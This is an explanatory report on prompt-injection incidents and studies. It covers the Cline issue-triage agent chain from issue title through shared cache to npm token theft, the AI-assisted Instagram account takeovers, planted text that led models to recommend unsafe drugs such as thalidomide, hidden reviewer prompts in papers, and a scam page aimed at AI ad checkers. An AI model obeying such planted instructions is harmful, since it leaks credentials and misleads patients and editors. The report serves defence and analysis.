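Cline develops its software in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue there, usually a bug report or a request. On 21 December 2025 Cline added an AI agent to sort incoming issues, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account of the incident. The agent used Claude, Anthropic's hosted model. Opening an issue was enough to start the agent, and it could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked.

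The agent's configuration copied each issue's title straight into the model's prompt. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, realised that a title could therefore carry instructions. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) reports that Claude ran the researcher's code in every test on a copy of Cline's project.

This did not yet give an attacker much. The agent's job could read Cline's code, which was public anyway, but could not change it. The only secret it could reach directly was the key to the Anthropic service. The publishing credentials belonged to a separate job, which released a test version of Cline every night.

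The two jobs shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time. Willison explains that both jobs looked for their stored files under the same name. An attacker who could run code in the issue-sorting job could therefore replace those files with tampered ones. The nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials.

Those credentials, called tokens, also worked for Cline's main releases. npm, a public registry from which developers install software, ties this type of token to a package, and Cline published the nightly and main versions of its command-line tool as one package. The marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie tokens to the publisher, so the nightly token also worked for the main extension. Khan warned that a single issue could lead to a malicious update for the extension, which had passed 5 million installs.

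### What the researcher, the maintainers and the attacker did

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company. Michael Bargury later reconstructed the attacker's actions from archived GitHub records. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Bargury found that someone had copied Khan's method before Khan published it, probably from the public copy of Cline's project that Khan had used for testing.

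| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline | Added the AI agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan | Reported the flaw privately |
| 28 January | Unknown GitHub account | Opened an issue with planted instructions in Cline's real project, then closed it about five minutes later |
| 31 January to 3 February | Unknown | Nightly release jobs failed in a way that suggested tampering |
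| 9 February | Khan and Cline | Khan published the flaw; Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | Anonymous emailer | Told Khan that they had working Cline credentials, which Khan passed on to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline | Told Khan that it had revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February | Unknown party | Published the unauthorised version |

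The planted issue appeared 12 days before Khan went public, so the publication cannot have prompted it. By then, Cline had already had Khan's report for almost four weeks. It could have prevented that attempt by switching off the agent, as it did less than half an hour after the flaw became public.

The type of mistake was also known before Cline made it. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025), published on 4 December 2025, described research into how injected prompts could make AI agents in build systems leak secrets. Khan writes that this research, by the security firm Aikido, had outlined the exact misconfiguration that Cline later used.

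Cline failed a second time on 9 February, when its staff responded by deleting the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Rizwan writes that they checked an npm management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The anonymous email gave Cline another chance to catch the error, but the company replied that its credentials were safe. The unauthorised release came six days later.

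### What the unauthorised version did

The release, version 2.3.0, installed a second program called OpenClaw without asking users. OpenClaw is a legitimate AI agent that people run on their own computers. According to Rizwan, the rest of the package was identical to the previous version, apart from the version number, and nobody accessed users' data. The editor extensions were unaffected.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security firm StepSecurity detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it was published. The release remained the current version for about eight hours. The figure of 4,000 downloads also comes from StepSecurity, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). That figure is plausible because the tool normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300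 every eight hours. But automated systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have been affected. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low. OpenClaw is not malicious, and the release did not start the background service it needs to run. Cline also rated the incident low severity, but Bargury objected that the severity of such a breach is "as high as it gets".

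The assessments differ because some consider the harm done and others the access gained. The harm to users was small, mostly the work of finding and removing an unwanted program. The access was serious, because whoever held the token could have published a version that stole passwords or source code from the same machines. None of Cline's defences prevented this, and users avoided it only because the attacker chose a harmless program.

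### No filter to bypass

The agent's published configuration has no content filter between the issue and the model. Any checks Anthropic may have run on the incoming text did not stop Khan's tests. Claude's training was therefore the only known barrier to the planted instructions, and it failed in every one of those tests.

This was therefore not strictly a filter bypass, but it shows what can happen when hostile text reaches a model with powerful tools, whether the text got past a filter or there was no filter. A filter might have helped, but the planted title looked like a routine setup step and did not itself contain the harmful code. Microsoft's classifier had missed a similarly ordinary-looking email in EchoLeak.

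Several conventional safeguards would have broken the chain even if Claude had obeyed:

- **Fewer permissions.** Sorting bug reports does not require the ability to run commands. Rizwan writes that giving a model this power while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning that any of them could run commands on the machine.
- **Restricted access to the agent.** *GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in software build systems, recommends a direct fix for a similar agent, which is to let only a project's members or owners start it. Outsiders could still report bugs.
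- **A separate cache.** If the release job had not reused stored files, an attacker controlling the issue-sorting job would have had no route through the cache to the publishing credentials.
- **Proper revocation.** If Cline had deleted the right token on 9 February, the attacker could not have used it on 17 February.

Revocation was only a partial safeguard because it came after the theft. Anyone who had stolen the extension's tokens could have used them until Cline replaced them on 9 February. Cline later checked every version of the extension published since 21 December against its own records and found no unauthorised release.

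Cline has since removed the AI agent and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. Each release now gets its permission from a specific automated job instead of a long-lived npm token that could be stolen. Releases also carry a signed record of where they came from.

### Is the link between the injection and the theft proven?

The link between the GitHub issue of 28 January and the compromised release is a strong inference, but the evidence for what happened between them is circumstantial. An archive of public GitHub activity preserved the issue, which somebody later deleted. Rizwan confirms that the attacker published the release with the token that Cline had failed to revoke.

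The evidence includes the failed release jobs, which matched the traces left by a tool Khan had previously published to demonstrate cache tampering. Khan considered the AI agent the most obvious way in but wrote that the original route was unclear. The evidence also includes the anonymous email, whose sender claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension marketplaces. The npm token was still active, although Cline says it had already replaced the one for OpenVSX.

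The published evidence does not show that Claude obeyed the planted issue on Cline's real system, or that the token left that system. Khan had reproduced only the first step, and only on a copy. The script that the issue would have led Claude to was gone by the time Bargury looked for it. There is also no direct evidence that the person who planted the issue published the release three weeks later.

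Bargury still attributes both to the same person with high confidence, and suspects the person was looking for security flaws to earn rewards. The account had probed a test project belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier. A search for rewards would explain why the release did no real damage, but installing software on strangers' computers goes far beyond normal security research.

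Other accounts vary in how certain they are that the attacker stole the token through the agent. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have stolen it but does not say that it happened this way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent. The Hacker News goes beyond the evidence by stating that events followed exactly the sequence Khan had predicted. Theft through the agent is still the best explanation, because somebody tried that route on the real system and signs of cache tampering appeared within days.

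### A better-documented attempt, and similar flaws elsewhere

Ten days after the Cline release, another attacker tried to attack Datadog, which makes monitoring software, with planted instructions. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) describes the attempt using Datadog's own logs, a kind of record that is missing from the Cline case. An account that claimed to be an AI agent opened two issues aimed at a Claude-based agent that assigned bug reports to teams. Claude recognised both as attacks and carried on with its normal work. Datadog found that even if Claude had obeyed, the attacker could not have reached sensitive secrets or changed the project's code.

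The same attacker did get into another Datadog project, through an ordinary programming mistake that treated a file's name as a command. It added a harmless change on a side branch, but Datadog's restrictions protected the main code. The attack was part of a wider campaign. InfoQ (2026) reports that the attacker ran code in five of the seven projects it targeted, including Trivy, a popular security scanner. According to Pillar Security, the attacker stole Trivy's marketplace credentials and published a malicious extension that tried to use developers' AI assistants to steal the developers' keys. The extension's payload was far more dangerous than the one in the Cline release.

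Claude's refusals at Datadog are encouraging, but they do not show that a model's training is enough to prevent such attacks. The text planted there was an open command to ignore the model's instructions, while the text at Cline looked like part of the job. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker has a 21.7% chance of a successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6 with 100 attempts, and a 58.4% chance against the weaker Haiku 4.5 with 10. When they wrote, more than 10,000 public workflows used the same Claude component as Cline and Datadog, although many may have had much tighter permissions than Cline's.

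Researchers have since demonstrated similar attacks on the AI companies' own projects. Google deleted three AI workflows after Pillar Security showed that a public issue could make one agent send commands to another with more privileges, according to The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026). The safeguard checked only that the commands came from a trusted account, which the manipulated agent had. In November 2026, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described an attack route in OpenAI's coding tool much like the one used against Cline, from an issue-labelling agent through a cache towards the published software.

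Attackers can also steal such credentials without manipulating a model. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* describes a campaign that used 4,837 compromised GitHub accounts and stole credentials from at least 1,835 projects. The attackers altered the projects' automated jobs directly, using access the compromised accounts already had.

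## Unauthorised access without a filter bypass: Instagram account recovery in 2026

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool to send password reset links to their own email addresses. Meta, which owns Instagram, said up to 20,225 accounts were affected. Neither Meta nor the press reported that anyone had bypassed a content filter. The case is therefore a useful control for Mindgard's warning about filter bypasses, because it involves large-scale unauthorised access through an AI system without one.

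### How the takeovers worked

Meta rolled out its AI support assistant in March 2026 because users who lost their accounts had long been unable to reach a human, according to Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026). Meta (2025) had promised "simpler verification" in account recovery. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the assistant could reset passwords itself and that its product page advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions".

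Meta calls the recovery tool High Touch Support (HTS). A locked-out user can ask it to email a password reset link, which should go only to an address already associated with the account. In the attacks, the link went to whatever address the attacker gave. The attacker then chose a new password and logged in. Videos that hackers posted on the messaging app Telegram showed a similar attack, in which the assistant sent a one-time code to a new address. TechCrunch verified that a mailbox an attacker controlled had received a code, according to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions*.

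Some attackers wanted publicity and others wanted money. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that pro-Iranian images and messages briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than $500,000.

The Obama White House account, the best-known victim, may not have been hacked this way. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it involved this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Meta spokesperson Andy Stone also called claims that hackers had used the flaw against world leaders "totally false", MyJoyOnline reports.

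### Up to 20,225 accounts

*Data Breach Notices* (Office of the Maine Attorney General, 2026) lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, counts 37 affected users in the state. These are people without two-factor authentication whose password someone had reset through the tool and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls the figure an upper bound because some of them may have reset their own passwords and logged in. An owner who had lost access to an old mailbox and gave the tool a new address could have left much the same record as a thief. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* applies the same reasoning to the full count of 20,225.

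*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, but Meta gave that figure as an upper bound. The upper bound holds only if Meta found every suspicious reset. Telegram users had been discussing the vulnerability since March, according to *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (Engadget, 2026). If anyone used it before 17 April, Meta's count may have missed those cases.

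The total of 20,225 in the Maine listing probably includes users outside the United States, although the listing does not specify this. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the US population, so if all the victims were American, about 200 would be expected in the two states. Meta reported 67. Two small states give only a rough estimate, especially if attackers chose accounts for their usernames.

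Anyone who got into an account could have seen:

- the owner's email address, phone number and date of birth
- photos, videos and stories
- direct messages
- account activity and past interactions
- profile information
- connected accounts and linked services

Meta says it does not know which of this information, if any, the attackers looked at. For private individuals, the direct messages are probably the most sensitive part. They include messages from other people, so the number of people whose data was at risk could be well above the number of accounts.

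### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check?

Most press accounts blamed the chatbot. Reuters wrote that attackers had persuaded it to reset credentials without verifying their identity, and cited experts who called this prompt injection. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* used the same term and also described the assistant as a confused deputy, because it could change email addresses and reset passwords for people who had not logged in.

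Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Amber Hannah, the Meta lawyer who signed the letter, blamed a bug in "a separate code path". The system should have rejected any request whose address differed from the one on the account, but it sent the link anyway.

These explanations call for different fixes. If the attackers persuaded the chatbot, Meta needs a model that is harder to persuade or a filter that recognises manipulation, and some new wording might still work. If the cause was a missing comparison, Meta can add the comparison and bring back the same chatbot. Taking the chatbot offline without fixing the code would not be enough if attackers could reach that code some other way.

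There is weak evidence that this happened. Stone said on Monday 1 June that Meta had fixed the problem, but on Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts and hackers claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that some developers claimed Meta had only removed a support button and left the systems behind it vulnerable. If they were right, this would support Meta's explanation of the cause but cast doubt on its assurance about the fix. However, the claim is unconfirmed, and some of the users who reported losses on Tuesday may have lost their accounts earlier without noticing.

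"Prompt injection" is a poor description of the attack. Willison (2026) thought that the attack "hardly even qualifies" and blamed Meta for letting a support bot complete an account takeover. In EchoLeak, the attacker's text had to divert the model from the employee's question. The Instagram attackers instead said they had lost access to an account, which was the problem the tool was meant to help with. The model could not tell from their messages that they were lying about who they were.

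"Confused deputy" fits better, and it leads to the same remedy as Meta's explanation. The Decoder argues that a password reset should require a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the email address already on file, and that the route open to the assistant had no such check. Meta and its critics agree that this check was missing, and their main dispute is whether the AI tool shares the blame.

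The hackers' videos show a conversation but not the software behind it. Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, and it did not explain in its letter what the tool did with a request before the faulty code ran, or whether Instagram's older recovery forms used the same code. If they did, the bug could have existed without any AI. Meta's explanation of the immediate cause is still more convincing, because it identifies a specific error that would produce the results the hackers showed. But a recovery tool that can send a stranger the means to take over an account has a serious design problem, even if the language model worked as Meta intended.

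### Did two-factor authentication stop the attack?

Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The Decoder wrote that the attackers bypassed 2FA entirely, and IBTimes UK reported that some researchers believed the attackers had hijacked accounts with 2FA turned on. Meta, however, says attackers could log in only if the owner had not turned 2FA on.

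The evidence favours Meta. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who published the video said their method failed on accounts with any form of multi-factor authentication. They had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts but had not got into them.

That distinction may explain the conflicting reports, because the first signs of an attack could have looked similar whether or not the attacker managed to log in. An owner with 2FA could have received unexpected reset messages, or found that the old password no longer worked, and reasonably concluded that someone had broken in. CPO Magazine reports that Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee whose accounts were among those hacked, described a changed password, further reset attempts and repeated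 logouts.

Meta's figure of 20,225 doesn't show whether attackers entered any accounts protected by 2FA, because Meta counted only accounts without it.

If Meta and the hackers are right, accounts with 2FA also provide a natural comparison with those without it. The tool handled the same kind of request and sent the same kind of link for both, but attackers failed when the login system required a second proof of identity, because nothing they typed to the chatbot could change that requirement.

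### What a content filter could have detected

If Meta had put filters like Azure's in front of the tool, neither the harmful-content filter nor the prompt-attack filter would have had anything to detect. The request in the hackers' video was a short, polite message with a username and a new email address.

A genuine owner who had lost access to an old mailbox might send the same message as an attacker. A filter strict enough to stop the attackers would also have stopped many of the people the tool was meant to help. More training data would not have solved this, because nothing in the text distinguished the owner from the attacker. Screening the tool's answers would have had the same problem, since the tool also confirms that a link is on its way when a genuine owner recovers an account.

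A filter might work better against other attacks on the same kind of tool. The Decoder describes an unconfirmed second method, aimed at Facebook's recovery process, in which the request reportedly included a jailbreak-style instruction. A classifier could plausibly recognise that instruction, but an attacker would not need it if an ordinary request worked.

Meta could also have used fraud detection to look for suspicious behaviour, such as one email address appearing in requests for many accounts. Fraud detection uses information that a content filter doesn't receive, but it still relies on estimates that attackers can try to influence. According to Engadget, the assistant appears to have treated location as a sign of ownership, and the attackers disguised their location. The Decoder, citing the security blog The CyberSec Guru, reports that some attackers also passed an automated identity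 check with AI-generated selfie videos of the account owner.

According to Meta, the attackers supplied addresses with no previous connection to the accounts, so an ownership check in ordinary code, comparing each address with the one on file, would have stopped every such takeover, however the attacker worded the request.

The check also turns away owners who can no longer open their old email. The Decoder suggests that they could prove who they are through a notification to a device that Instagram has already verified. Someone who has lost both the mailbox and the phone would be harder to identify, and might need a selfie video or a review by a member of staff. Attackers would then concentrate on that route, but the check would still have blocked the easier attack, which took only a short chat.

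### Why permission checks belong outside the model

The application has better evidence of who owns an account than the user's message: the registered email address, the devices the owner has used and whether the person has logged in. The code that carries out the reset should check that evidence every time it runs. The model can still work out what the user wants and request the reset, but it should not be able to approve it.

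After the Instagram incident, Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told CPO Magazine that deciding what an AI agent may do is harder than establishing who someone is. Both work for companies that sell security products, but the incident supports their argument, as does the Cline case, in which the agent had powers it did not need.

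Checks in code can fail too. According to Meta, one such failure caused the takeovers, and a company that moves its checks out of the model could make the same mistake. But these mistakes are much easier to find, because a tester can request a reset with the wrong address and see whether a link arrives. Repeating that test on every route to the reset function would cover the rule, whereas no set of tests can cover everything a person might say to a chatbot. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) reports that Meta said at the assistant's launch that it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems. Either those tests did not include a wrong address or the bug appeared later.

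The reset system would still need such a check if people replaced the chatbot. The Next Web assumes that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers also trick human support staff into giving them access. A rule in the reset system would protect the account even if an attacker persuaded the employee or the model to help.

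### Meta's response and the legal aftermath

Meta says that on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the faulty code had produced. It also made the owners of potentially affected accounts pass a security check before logging in, and told them to reset their passwords. Meta gives 31 May as the date of discovery, which conflicts with The Decoder's report of an emergency fix on the evening of 29 May.

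The company promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms. Its letter to Nebraska mentions no change to the language model and no new content filter, which fits its explanation of the cause.

Instagram began sending security warnings to targeted users in the first days of June, and the Maine listing dates formal notification to 19 June. Meta did not offer identity theft protection. According to The Decoder, it had earlier resisted calling the incident a data breach, arguing that nobody had broken into its own systems.

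There appears to be no public record of a lawsuit or regulatory investigation over the incident, or of the tool being relaunched. A *Class Action Complaint* (2024) accuses Meta of doing nothing for users who lose their accounts to hackers, and blames layoffs that cut its customer support team in late 2022 and early 2023. The plaintiffs filed it in September 2024, about 18 months before Meta gave account recovery to its AI assistant.

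## Manipulated decisions: medical advice, peer review and advertisement checks

Meta could have stopped the Instagram takeovers by comparing two email addresses, but no such check can settle whether a treatment suits a patient, a research paper deserves publication or an advertisement is honest. When an application leaves these judgements to a model, they depend on the model's input. An outsider who can add text to a medical record, manuscript or web page may therefore be able to change the judgement without stealing data or entering an account.

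This is indirect prompt injection aimed at a decision. The evidence reaches a different point on the chain of harm in each setting:

| Setting | Real attempt | Changed output | Changed decision | Harmed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | None known outside research and security tests | Yes, in experiments | Yes, by doctors working on test cases | None known |
| Peer review | Yes, in at least 18 papers | Yes, in experiments | None documented | None documented |
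| Advertisement checks | Yes, on a scam page | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Unsafe treatments in simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, December 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through 12 medical scenarios three times with planted instructions and three times without, which made 216 dialogues in total.

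Each dialogue had six turns. In the third, the patient asked about treatment, and a program added the planted text to that message, as a compromised plug-in might. In the milder scenarios, this text used the patient's details to promote a product such as red ginseng. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented studies or guidelines. An attack counted as successful if the model's main recommendation at the fourth turn was unsafe for that patient.

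The attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%), while the models made unsafe recommendations in 4 of the 108 dialogues without planted text. The attacks worked every time on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and in 30 of 36 dialogues on Claude. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 attacked dialogues.

The most dangerous recommendation was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended it in all six attempts, and Claude refused all three times. Other scenarios involved oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a tension headache, and a painkiller that can be fatal when taken with the patient's antidepressant. The paper gives a success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous group of scenarios, but its list of scenarios implies 42 of 45, or 93.3%. The figures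 for this group and the next most dangerous one seem to be swapped.

In October 2025 Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three flagship models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. These results show that the attack was possible, but fifteen runs of one scenario are too few to estimate how often it would work. In this version, malicious code in the patient's browser altered the message on its way to the model. An attacker with that much control could probably rewrite the answer on the patient's screen instead of manipulating the model.

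No patients or clinicians took part, so the experiment measured only changes in the outputs, not whether anyone would act on them. Someone would still have had to prescribe the thalidomide or the opioids. But a patient can buy ginseng without asking a doctor, and in one scenario the output recommended it to a patient with intestinal bleeding.

### Later tests, and one on a chatbot in use

The makers of all six models have since released stronger ones. The medical tests published in 2026 used other methods, so none is a direct repeat. Their attack success rates are mostly lower but still high for a medical product.

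In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) took 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam and added to each one a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. They counted how often models that had answered correctly switched to the attacker's choice. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, switched in 28.7% of cases, and the older Llama-3.3-70B in 52.2%. These rates don't prove that newer models are safer than the ones in the JAMA experiment, because the task was different. A random wrong answer is often harder to argue for than a treatment that researchers picked for each scenario.

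Sakib and colleagues also tested systems in which several AI agents discuss a case, like a panel of specialists, before deciding. The attack succeeded in 21.7% to 60.9% of cases, depending on the system and the model. Discussion did not reliably help because every agent had read the same planted passage. With Llama, most of the panel agreed on the same wrong answer in almost two thirds of attacked cases, compared with about a fifth of cases without an attack.

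A successful attack does not always produce dangerous advice. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 open models on *MPIB*, a collection of 9,697 medical test cases, and graded the answers by how badly they could hurt a patient. The rate of severe harm could differ substantially from the rate of successful attacks. When the planted text was in a reference document rather than the user's question, a larger share of the failures were only moderately harmful.

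Some apparent manipulation is also just models favouring the document they see first. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose between a genuine clinical guideline and a tampered copy. The models chose the tampered copy in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. They picked the first guideline 72.7% of the time. Their accuracy was 82.3% when the genuine guideline came first and 36.7% when it came second, so an attacker might gain more by getting a document to the top of the search results than by wording it well.

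Mindgard, which issued the original warning about Azure's filters, came closest to testing a working service. In January 2026 it fed fake regulatory updates to a chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the chatbot then gave a standard dose for OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, that was three times the typical level. The finding drew attention because Doctronic also runs a pilot in Utah in which an AI system renews certain prescriptions without a doctor directly signing off.

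According to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), Doctronic and the state replied that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot. Doctronic also told MedCity News (2026) that text from a chatbot does not authorise a prescription and that the test did not affect other users. The pilot excludes new prescriptions, changes to treatment and all controlled substances, which would rule out a larger dose of OxyContin. If this account is right, Mindgard changed the chatbot's output but could not have changed a prescribing decision. Mindgard was also the user in its own test, so its false updates could not have misled anyone else.

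### Hidden instructions in research papers

Some researchers now use AI to help review papers submitted to journals and conferences. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, using white or microscopic text. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv, a public archive for papers posted before or during review.

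Ten of the papers contained text asking the model for a positive review, three contained text asking it to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three contained an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because authors could include the text in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

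One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this defence hard to believe. A trap only has to reveal AI use, for instance by making the review discuss the wrong paper, but all 18 instructions asked for something that would benefit the authors.

Whether such instructions work depends heavily on the model and on what the reviewer asks it. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But *Publish to Perish* (2025), a study of the same kind of attack, found no clear effect from one of the real instructions. The model ignored the request to leave out weaknesses, and it rated the paper very highly even without the hidden text. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions made no difference when the reviewer had asked for critical comments. A later overview, *The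 Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), describes some AI reviewers as highly vulnerable and others as much more resistant.

People have tried to manipulate reviews with hidden instructions, and this has worked in experiments. A hidden instruction would change a decision only if the reviewer used AI, often against the rules, and submitted its verdict with little checking, and the editor gave that review enough weight. These accounts include no acceptance traced to a hidden instruction. If a paper has been accepted this way, those harmed include authors who lost a place to a weaker paper, and they would have no way of knowing.

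Publishers disagree about whether reviewers may use AI. Elsevier prohibits it, while Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed some use and 22% gave no guidance. A ban is difficult to enforce. AI may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after the release of ChatGPT.

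The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) openly used AI reviewing at its 2026 conference, where every paper received an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. The AI review contained no score, and senior committee members saw it before the authors and other reviewers did. Hidden text in a paper could still make the AI review more favourable, but it could not raise a score that counts towards acceptance, and the committee could compare the AI review with the human ones.

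Lin also recommends screening submissions automatically and penalising authors who hide instructions in them. One screening method compares the text that a computer extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. A mismatch reveals hidden text, so the method doesn't have to judge whether a sentence is an instruction.

### A scam advertisement written for an AI checker

Some advertising systems use AI to decide whether to accept an advertisement. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a scam page designed to influence such a check. The page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to make an AI checker approve the page, most of them hidden from human visitors.

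Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a checker in use, although a heading in its report calls this case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review. The report does not name an advertising platform that accepted the page or describe how any checker classified it. The case is therefore good evidence that someone attempted an attack, but it does not show that any checker's output changed.

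Somebody may have lost money to the page, but a confirmed victim would not prove that the injection caused the loss, because scam pages also reach people through emails, search results and advertisements that no AI has checked. To show that it did, an investigator would need the checker's record of approving the advertisement, and preferably a second run on the same page with the hidden text removed.

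If the attack did work, it would need fewer other failures to cause harm than the medical or academic attacks. An ad checker is itself a kind of content filter, so fooling it changes its decision directly. Unless a person or another system also reviews the advertisement, the public sees it next, as in Mindgard's example of abusive social media posts.

Unit 42 also found a personal website with hidden text telling AI recruiters that its owner was extremely qualified, a real version of the doctored CV that David C describes. Unit 42 has little information about which of these attempts succeed, so it classifies them by what the attacker wanted, and its severity ratings reflect that intent rather than the damage done.

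### Can a filter recognise an argument?

None of the three settings includes a confirmed bypass of a separate content filter. Lee and colleagues describe no such filter in front of their models, although they suspect keyword checks may have contributed to Claude's refusals. The reviewers' tools and the ad checker are unidentified, so whether they had filters is unknown.

Sakib and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what a filter would have done, because they tested several injection detectors, though not the commercial filters from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. For a panel of agents running on Llama, the best detector cut the attacks' average success rate from 60.9% to 23.9%. Each of the two attacks that gave the model an instruction was stopped by at least one existing defence. But a note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on the wrong answer succeeded in 31% of cases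 with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against the defence that worked best on it.

Such a note contains no command and reads like the assessments that doctors write in patient records every day, so it poses the same problem for a filter as the Instagram attackers' ordinary requests. A study of 20 models, reported in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*, found that they accepted false medical claims about 9% of the time when the wording was casual and 46% of the time when the same claims appeared in formal clinical language.

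That study also found that models were less likely to accept a claim when it relied on a senior clinician's endorsement, which seems to contradict the success of the specialists' note. The form of the text may explain the difference. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, thinks that models have learned to discount the tricks of internet arguments but not the language of medical documents.

Text can shift a model's choice even when nobody is attacking the model. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement before a patient's case. Across 12 models, including some from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of answers choosing the advertised drug rose from 35% to 47.6%. In four of the 33 cases, the share rose from 0% to 100%.

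Most of these shifts were between appropriate treatments, and the advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs. The researchers did not measure any effect on prescriptions or patients. But there was no reason for a prompt-attack filter to block the text, since it was an honest advertisement for a real medicine. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a study showing a similar problem in peer review, in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. A filter that treated such rewriting as an attack would also penalise authors for writing well.

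A more promising approach is to check whether the facts support the argument. When planted text had misled a system, Sakib and colleagues asked the same model, in a separate step, to judge that text against the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases. They used this result to build a defence that removes unsupported opinions from the record and asks the system to decide again. On the exam questions, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate to between 4% and 7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary cases.

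The defence did less well on cases from MPIB, where the model writes free-text advice, reducing the share of harmful answers from 26–33% to 12–20%. It also relies on the patient's recorded findings being true, so a forged test result would presumably be harder to catch than a forged opinion. A conference has even fewer facts to check against, because a reviewer cannot look up a paper's originality in a table of results.

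### Do people notice manipulated advice?

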